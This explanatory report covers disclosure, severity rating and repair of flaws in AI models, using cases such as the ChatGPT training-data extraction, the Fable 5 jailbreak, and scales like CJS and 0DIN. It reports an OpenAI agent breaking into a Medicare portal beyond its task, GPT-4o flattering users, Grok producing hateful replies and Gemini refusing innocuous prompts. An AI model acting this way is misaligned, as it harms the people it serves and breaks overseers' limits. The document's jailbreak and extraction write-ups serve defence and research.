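FLARE-AI is meant to make the first part of this easier. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has harmed anyone. This choice draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others.

The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. A yes to the third stops the ordinary process and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

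Next, the reporter describes the flaw and the affected system. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can fill up to 30. A name such as "Claude" covers several models and versions, which people may use through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, so an engineer who knows only the name may have to ask for more detail before trying to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI also uses the product the reporter selects to suggest relevant policies and possible recipients.

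The software then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The reporter can just download it, and by default the service keeps no copy. Alternatively, the reporter can choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends them the report through direct connections or official email addresses. Reports sent to CERT/CC enter the process it already uses for software.

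This should save time for reporters and for the staff who sort reports. Longpre and colleagues improved the form after testing it with security researchers, but they have not yet measured its effect on reporting rates or sorting times. They also acknowledge that collecting information about unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. Sending a report to every affected developer does not oblige any of them to reply.

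### What a developer has to accept

A developer may receive a report and still not be convinced that there is a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why flaws are harder to demonstrate in models than in conventional software. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message is weak evidence of a flaw, but a simple way to get any message past the filter is much more serious.

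To judge whether a report shows a flaw, a developer needs to know how many cases the researcher tested and how the researcher chose them, as well as what the system got wrong. Suppose a developer states that its filter misses 10% of malicious files, and a researcher submits 20 that it missed. If the researcher tried 200 files, the result matches the stated rate. If the researcher tried only 40, the filter missed half of them, which looks like a flaw unless the researcher picked files that were especially hard to catch.

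Cattell and colleagues want developers to publish a fuller model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. The fuller card would set out what the model is for, how well it should perform and which problems the developer does not intend to fix. They use "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, a broader definition than one based on harm. A reporter would submit examples of the model's behaviour and explain how they contradict the card. The developer would check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour falls within scope and violates the stated purpose. It could also ask for more data.

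If the developer refused, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. In conventional software, reporters in this position usually publish their findings, and other people can often test them. When only the developer can inspect a model, the evidence needed to settle the dispute may be confidential. The panel could examine it privately and rule on whether the flaw exists. Cattell and colleagues expected few cases to get that far. The panel is the most useful part of their proposal because it could overrule developers, but developers would have to agree to that, so it is probably also the hardest part to get adopted.

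### The trial on OLMo

In August 2024 the organisers of Generative Red Team 2 tried out much of this process at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, alongside WildGuard, a second model that filtered harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote deliberately ambitious claims into the model card and invited the hackers to disprove them. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a prize fund of $10,000 (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

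Participants had to show that a problem was important, that their evidence supported it and that the problem contradicted the documentation. Most first attempts failed to show importance, often because the participant had found only one prompt that produced a harmful answer. The panel already knew this could happen and wanted evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day, it introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants then began to mass-produce individual jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

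Both the original standard and the later change annoyed one security engineer. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. They also say the event would have failed without staff who could talk participants through their reports in person, which is not possible when reports go to an email address.

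Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice. While reviewing the jailbreaks, the panel also found that WildGuard's connection to OLMo was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of returning a guaranteed refusal.

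The immediate changes were to the documentation. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of both models to benefit, but the trial did not measure how long a repair would take. They describe the timing of disclosure as an open question. The trial was also a limited test of the independent panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned for outside experts to settle disputes, but the trial's panel came from the organisations responsible for OLMo's safety, with volunteers to help participants make their case.

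### Ninety days for ChatGPT

By then, researchers had already applied the usual software embargo to a flaw in a commercial model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce text from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Some of the output included real people's contact details.

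According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, researchers first noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023. They realised on 31 July that it was outputting training data, sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI therefore heard of the flaw 50 days after the researchers first noticed it, and the full explanation became public after 140 days. The researchers also sent drafts to the makers of the other models in the study, although the attack on ChatGPT did not seem to work on any other commercial model they tested.

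The embargo protected less than it might have because the method was partly public weeks before the 90 days began. Nasr and colleagues note that other people independently found the underlying behaviour in early August, and at least one posted about it on Twitter without recognising the text as training data. The embargo mainly withheld the explanation of why the behaviour mattered.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed in those 90 days. Security Affairs, a trade publication, reported that the company had blocked the attack, either by training the model to refuse such prompts or by filtering them out, but had left the vulnerability in the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* mentions both methods as ways someone could patch the attack, but does not say that OpenAI used either. It adds that such a patch would be incomplete because the model would still have memorised its training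 data, and a different prompt might bring it out.

Later work supports that concern. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. This suggests that 90 days can be long enough to block one method while the memorisation behind it lasts for years, though it does not show that OpenAI's fix for the original attack failed.

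### The Medicare portal

Developers also have to find flaws themselves and tell the people affected, and OpenAI was slow to do so in 2026 after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or browsing the web. OpenAI was testing this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a task that involved researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

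OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was certainly necessary, but the portal had a security hole that other people might have found, and its operator could not close the hole without knowing about it.

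OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a public inbox. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

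The agency confirmed that its portal was vulnerable 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI recorded the incident up to 54 days after the break-in and emailed the agency at least 29 days after that. The agency then took five days to read the message and check the claim.

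## Deciding how urgent a flaw is

After confirming a flaw, a developer must decide how quickly to act and how much disruption to harmless users the fix is worth. Software engineers can start from a CVSS score, which rates a vulnerability's severity, but AI developers had no agreed scale for jailbreaks in June 2026. That month, a report about Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

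### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After the government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and a second model on Friday 12 June. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

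Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began.

These dates are not enough to work out how long the repair took. Anthropic's account leaves out when Amazon's researchers found the technique, when they told the company and when the classifier was ready. At most 21 days passed between the release of the flawed model and the announcement of the repair. If the classifier was running when access returned, the public could use the unrepaired Fable 5 for only about three days, because the suspension stopped all use, harmful or not.

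### Anthropic's case that the flaw was minor

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It reports that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability, and names eight of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart and allowed only routine defensive work.

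The strength of this evidence depends on what the other models had to do. Finding a vulnerability in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a passage someone has already picked out, and Anthropic does not describe how it prompted the other models. The comparison also covers only the results in Amazon's report. These can understate what the technique could produce, because a researcher who has shown that a bypass works may have no reason to extract the most dangerous output possible.

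Anthropic's second argument is based on the design of its classifiers, which it deliberately sets to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests inside the margin, whereas a narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific dangerous behaviour and a universal one produces many. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

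If the safety margin is large enough, someone who gets past the safeguards may gain very little. A user who tricks Fable 5 into finding a bug that a free scanner also finds has jailbroken the model, but is no more dangerous than before.

The exploit demonstration fits this argument less well. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a fuller description of its safeguards, in which looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block it. The company could reply that blocking this exploit made no difference to attackers, since every other model it tested could write the same one. That is reasonable, but it means that rating the risk of a piece of code by the type of request can give a different result from rating it by the advantage it gives an attacker.

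### The case for acting first

In its account, Anthropic says that the export controls followed the Amazon report but does not explain the officials' reasoning. A temporary restriction is defensible even if one accepts Anthropic's tests. On 12 June, Fable 5 had been public for three days, and reviewing the evidence would take two weeks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards, so a successful bypass was a reason for alarm until someone had established its extent.

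However, export controls were poorly suited to that worry. A jailbreak works equally well for American citizens, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The order removed the risk only because Anthropic could not do this and had to cut off Americans too.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that good, the suspension looks excessive in hindsight, though strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. Anthropic doesn't say when the researchers reached this view, so the officials who ordered the suspension may not have known it.

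### What the repair cost

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though how much that figure means depends on how the company tested it. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging.

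Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the repair was worthwhile. If programmers send Fable 5 a million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocks one more in every 500, it would interrupt harmless work 2,000 more times a day. If people try the Amazon technique 50 times a day, that is about 40 interruptions for each attempt the repair stops. That would be justified if the technique produced a way to disable a power grid, but it would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone for a bug that Haiku 4.5 can also exploit. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the best reason for repairing it so quickly was probably to make the model available again.

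### Anthropic's draft scale

When it announced the relaunch, Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had none for when to act. It had begun drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, considered this significant because the leading AI companies had concluded that they needed a shared standard, as people who manage software vulnerabilities had years earlier.

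The first draft, from July 2026, covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes.

*Capability gain* is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, including comparable public models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to sort through it, for example to find the only two real vulnerabilities in a model's list of 50.

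*Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to work for every step of a multi-step attack. Anthropic also calls this axis universality, but counts only breadth within cybersecurity.

*Ease of weaponisation* measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a technique into a working attack. A jailbreak can therefore be simple to use even if its output helps expert hackers.

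*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A leak therefore raises the score even though the model has not changed, much as a CISA listing shortens the deadline for fixing a software flaw.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level. SecurityBrief UK reports that a total of 0 is informational and the highest totals are critical. A point counts the same on every axis, but if the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, simple or well known it is. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0.

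### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how capability gain affects a jailbreak's rating. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained something very valuable, and the jailbreak would get a higher rating. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would have a capability gain of 0 and be rated CJS-0, because Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it.

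The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating falls because the other tools available to attackers have improved. This makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first, since blocking a capability that attackers can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. It also means a CJS rating needs a date and can fall while the developer does nothing. If a developer leaves a serious jailbreak unrepaired for a year and its competitors' models catch up, the jailbreak may be rated informational by the end of the year, even though attacks during that year would have harmed their victims just as much.

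### Why a rating can rise but not fall

The total of the four scores sets a minimum level, which the rater can raise if the total seems to underestimate the danger. Even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak may require a response if a single output is serious enough, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software like Log4Shell in December 2021. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would have scored 0 for breadth, and its total might have been too low for the danger. The rater can also raise the level if the jailbreak could be more dangerous in combination with other findings the developer has not yet fixed.

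Anthropic also allows a higher rating when a jailbreak can't be mitigated soon because it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. This makes sense because a flaw that stays open longer does more harm in total, even if it is no more dangerous on any given day.

When nobody knows how to repair a flaw, a higher rating cannot speed up the repair, but it could justify other measures, such as closing accounts, limiting who can use the model or withdrawing it.

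### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal and says, without confirmation, that Anthropic may have helped write it. The Forum intends the framework as a common standard for companies, many of which have their own rating systems.

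The four measures are nearly the same, but three have new names and all run from 0 to 3. The table compares Anthropic's definitions with the Forum's as Tom's Hardware reports them.

| What it measures | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | *Capability gain.* 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | *Capability gain.* 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 3: abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
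| How widely the technique works | *Breadth.* 0: a single vulnerability | *Capability scope.* 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| How easy it is to use | *Ease of weaponisation.* Higher if the model does more of the work | *Ease of deployment.* 0: needs a knowledgeable person to steer it. 3: a novice can automate a task with little effort |
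| How easy it is to obtain | *Discoverability.* 0: months of specialist work, or a confidential report. Full score: already public | *Ease of discovery.* 0: needs very heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the results into a final rating from low to critical. This separates how much damage a jailbreak could do from how likely someone is to use it. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the other scores. The ceiling should limit the rating of a jailbreak that has a small gain but is easy and well known. In Anthropic's draft, such a jailbreak can still collect points for being easy and well known, because only a gain of 0 has a special effect.

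The top score for capability gain has also changed. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with a model that has no safeguards. The Forum's comparison may be easier to test, because a developer can run its own model with the safeguards off. But a weak model might give attackers nothing new even without safeguards, so the top score makes sense only for a model that is ahead of the available alternatives.

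The Forum also says that a flaw with a score of 0 still needs attention, but that ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, are enough to deal with it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model jailbroken to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better one.

Version 1.0 is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks.

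### Ratings and deadlines

Anthropic's draft does not attach a repair deadline to any level. An agency that has answered CISA's four questions about a software vulnerability knows how many days it has to fix it, but a developer that has rated a jailbreak CJS-3 knows only that it is more serious than a CJS-2. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions deadlines in the Forum's framework, so it is unclear whether it contains any. Kumari says the ratings should help organisations prioritise fixes. That would set the order of fixes, but a developer could still take months to fix the first flaw.

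Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic does not say when the mitigations must be complete or how soon remediation must follow. It makes no similar promise for less severe jailbreaks, including one that could cause a blackout but that nobody seems to have used yet.

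Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should let work start sooner after a report arrives. Services Australia lost almost 36 hours between receiving OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal and starting work on it. Constant monitoring helps less with the next stage, when somebody has to reproduce the jailbreak and compare its output with what other models can do. If confirming a severe jailbreak took as long as the review of the Amazon report, Anthropic could keep its promise and still start two weeks late. Confirmation would presumably be much faster during an attack on a power grid, since the damage would be visible.

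Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards so that others can test them. It does not define "quickly" in hours or days.

### Who does the scoring

The CJS draft doesn't require anyone outside the company to rate a flaw. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has most of the evidence and can run the tests, but it also has reasons to prefer a low score. A low rating lets its engineers carry on with other work and avoids a classifier that annoys paying customers. It may also help persuade a government that there is no emergency. Anthropic lost 19 days of general access to its newest model over a jailbreak that it considered minor, so it has a strong interest in a scale that would rate that jailbreak near the bottom. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw,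 is helping to write the framework, although it sells access to Claude and so has a commercial interest too.

If a researcher disputes the developer's rating, a common scale would at least let them see where they disagree. The researcher could, for example, accept the developer's score for breadth but challenge the one for capability gain. Researchers have their own incentive to rate flaws highly, since a critical finding attracts more attention than an informational one.

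The floor rule gives less protection against a biased developer than it seems to, because the developer still chooses the scores that make up the total. The rule only stops it from lowering the level once it has that total. The capability gain score matters most, because a 0 there ends the process, and the developer can justify a 0 by finding just one widely available model that produces the same output. An outsider could check this claim if the developer published the prompts and results, but the prompts are often what everyone wants to keep secret. A government testing body could check them in private, as could the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed flaws.

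The score also depends on other companies' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, describes running the same attacks against four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and none in the two strongest. If attackers can already get a dangerous capability from a badly protected model, a jailbreak that gets it from a well-protected one adds little, so its rating falls and the developer has less reason to repair it. Two developers with the same flaw could each point to the other's model and rate their own jailbreak at zero. A rule could prevent this by excluding any capability available only because of another unrepaired flaw from the comparison, but then the score would no longer reflect what an attacker gains.

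The raters also have to agree on whether a jailbreak worked. Testing produces too many answers for experts to read, so researchers often use automated evaluators, programs that judge whether an answer is harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of them with human judgments on two sets of answers. Three agreed well with the human raters, and the other three did less well, especially on ambiguous answers in which the model had not refused. These answers matter for severity ratings because a model that starts to answer may give useful information or only generalities. Anthropic made this kind of judgment when it said that the remaining answers after its Fable 5 repair lacked useful detail.

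### Flaws outside cybersecurity

Neither scale covers jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. Fable 5 has a separate classifier for biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company knowingly accepted many false positives there because misuse could be catastrophic. That decision was about how cautious to be before anyone reported a flaw, so it doesn't show how urgently Anthropic would repair one. The four axes could probably be adapted to biology. Discoverability would mean much the same as it does for cyber jailbreaks, but capability gain would be much harder to test. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer in minutes, but nobody can safely follow instructions for making a pathogen to check whether they work.

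0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, has a scale that covers more kinds of harm. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains how it calculates a score from 0 to 10, using the share of tested vendors affected (*V*), the share of tested models affected (*M*), the share of harmful subjects to which the technique can be adapted (*R*) and the average fidelity of the output (*F*):

10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

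In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

The formula has no term for how harmful the output is. Consider a technique that gets flawless instructions for a biological weapon from only one model and cannot be adapted to any other subject. With the same five vendors and ten models, it scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.65. A technique that works on all ten models and every subject, with 80% fidelity, scores 9.4 even if the subjects are much less dangerous. *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* reports that 0DIN uses the scale to sort hundreds of submissions a month and has added attributes for harm categories that were missing. A high score is useful to a bounty operator that deals with many vendors, but a developer deciding whether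 to wake its engineers needs to know what the technique can extract from its own model.

If a jailbreak works on every vendor's models, its 0DIN score rises because its reach is wider, but its capability gain on Anthropic's CJS scale may fall because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A flaw that affects the whole industry could therefore seem urgent to 0DIN and minor to each developer.

Kumari reports that Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak might produce only offensive text in a simple chatbot but expose customer records in an agent connected to a company's database. None of the four axes in either cyber scale measures what a particular copy of the model can access. For software, CISA takes a similar factor into account by having each agency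 determine whether its own machine is exposed to the internet.

These scales work worst for flaws that don't involve an attacker. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached hundreds of millions of people, but it gave attackers no new capability, and there was no technique to discover. A rating for such a flaw would need to account for how many people it affected and how badly, and the scales from Anthropic, the Forum and 0DIN include neither.

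## Fixes that leave the weights unchanged

A developer that wants to act on a flaw within hours or days usually changes the system around the model instead of the model's weights. The quickest change is an edit to the system prompt, which takes effect as soon as the new text reaches the servers. Blocking an account or switching off a feature can be about as fast. Changing a classifier's threshold only involves a single number, but the developer has to check how many harmless requests the new value would block. Retraining the classifier takes longer, usually weeks in the few cases with public dates. A developer can also send risky requests to a weaker model, but this requires a classifier to identify them.

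### Changing the instructions

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users of the social network X. xAI said it had updated some of the code that supplied the bot's instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update had accidentally restored old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Staff noticed the replies the next morning. xAI temporarily disabled the bot at about 3 pm that day, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

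xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a hateful thread, a model that followed these instructions would join in. By the night of 11 July, when it published its explanation, xAI had removed the old code and reorganised the system around it. Deleting three lines takes seconds, so most of those three days probably went on finding them and making sure they could not come back.

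An edit to the system prompt works best when the prompt caused the problem. It can also discourage behaviour that has another cause, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-4o's flattery before it withdrew that version. But the same prompt applies to every conversation, so an edit aimed at one fault can change unrelated answers. The model may also not follow the edit reliably.

Grok's prompts needed several fixes in 2025. In May the bot repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A week after the July incident, xAI announced two more faults in its new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The model searched the web when a user asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, and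 it looked up the views of xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, when asked what it thought. xAI responded by changing the prompts again.

xAI described the July fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is a fair description of the trigger, but instructions to match a hateful tone produce praise for Hitler only if the model complies, and the repair xAI described did not change the model's tendency to comply with such instructions.

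### Blocking accounts and switching off features

If a developer knows who is exploiting a flaw, it can close the account at once. Other people can still exploit the flaw, and the person may open another account. Blocking works best against misuse that takes many requests. A spammer who needs 10,000 messages may be blocked before getting most of them, but someone who needs one dangerous answer may have it before anybody notices. The developer also has to find the account first. Anthropic says that some of Fable 5's defences search past use for patterns of misuse, which can take time and can mistake a security researcher for a criminal. If the developer closes an innocent user's account, that user loses the whole service, whereas a classifier's mistake blocks only one answer.

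Switching off a feature stops everyone from exploiting a flaw in it, but also stops all the harmless uses. On 22 February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, which it had launched about three weeks earlier. Users had complained that the feature misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

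A Google executive explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous prompts.

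Google hasn't said how long it took to switch off images of people after deciding to, but it probably took hours. 9to5Google, a technology news site, mentions two earlier company statements in the same week, so only days can have passed between Google's first public response and the pause. The remedy took about six months. Google announced on 28 August, 188 days after the pause, that images of people would return (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Google said in *New in Gemini* that they would at first be available only to paying customers and only in English, so most users waited longer.

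The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, in place of Imagen 2. Google told users it had also improved its test sets and had people try to make the system misbehave. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of children. We can't tell how much of the 188 days went on correcting the original fault, because Google may have been waiting for Imagen 3 anyway. Google also had less reason to hurry because the pause had already stopped all the bad images of people, though each further month left Google and its customers without a useful feature.

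### Moving a threshold

A classifier scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the harmful requests and answers, but also more of the harmless ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
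|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 (80%) | About 5,000 (0.05%) |
| 0.7 | 900 (90%) | About 20,000 (0.2%) |
| 0.5 | 950 (95%) | About 100,000 (1%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks 100 more harmful requests a day but also 15,000 more harmless ones, or 150 for each additional harmful request blocked. Lowering it again to 0.5 blocks only 50 more harmful requests and another 80,000 harmless ones, or 1,600 for each. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that most blocked requests are harmless even at the highest threshold. At 0.5, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

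These numbers are invented, but developers face the same choice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic set its thresholds. The team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could wrongly block at most 0.5% more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT queries. A developer therefore has to decide how many false positives it will accept before it can choose the best threshold.

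A developer that has stored the scores of recent requests can change the classifier's threshold in minutes, because it can count how many of those requests a new threshold would have blocked. This helps only if the classifier already gives the new attack a somewhat elevated score. If a jailbreak scores 0.02 because nothing in the classifier's training data resembled it, a threshold low enough to catch it would also block a large part of the service's ordinary traffic.

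### Training a classifier on a new attack

The developer can instead teach the classifier to recognise the attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed making this the main defence. They observed that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and suggested that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and concentrate on blocking each new kind quickly. An update of this sort has six steps:

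1. **Collect.** The developer obtains at least one working example of the attack, from a report or by reviewing answers the model has already given.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises how the example works, then writes similar attacks with different harmful aims.
3. **Train.** The developer trains the existing classifier further on the example, the variants and a large number of harmless requests.
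4. **Set the threshold.** The developer chooses a value that keeps false positives within its limit. Peng and colleagues kept the refusal rate the same as before the update.
5. **Test.** The developer runs the new classifier on harmless traffic and on attacks it did not see in training.
6. **Release.** The new classifier replaces the old one. The developer can first let it score real traffic without blocking anything, to see what it would have done.

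Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small models from Meta and Mistral. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, checked the requests to each model. For each kind of jailbreak, they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants. They also prepared an altered version of each attack and withheld it from the defence, to imitate an attacker who changes a known method to get past an update.

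With only one example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and altered ones by 93.6%. It refused only slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement depended on the variants. Across both groups of attacks, 12% succeeded when the classifier had trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had trained on the full set of variants.

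They compared this with four other methods. One blocked requests that matched certain patterns of text, and it worked well against the familiar attacks but much less well against the altered ones. Another added a defensive instruction to the end of the user's prompt, which is similar to repairing the system prompt. This method beat the retrained classifier when neither had any variants, but it barely improved when given more. A developer might therefore use an instruction for the first few hours and switch to a classifier once the training data is ready.

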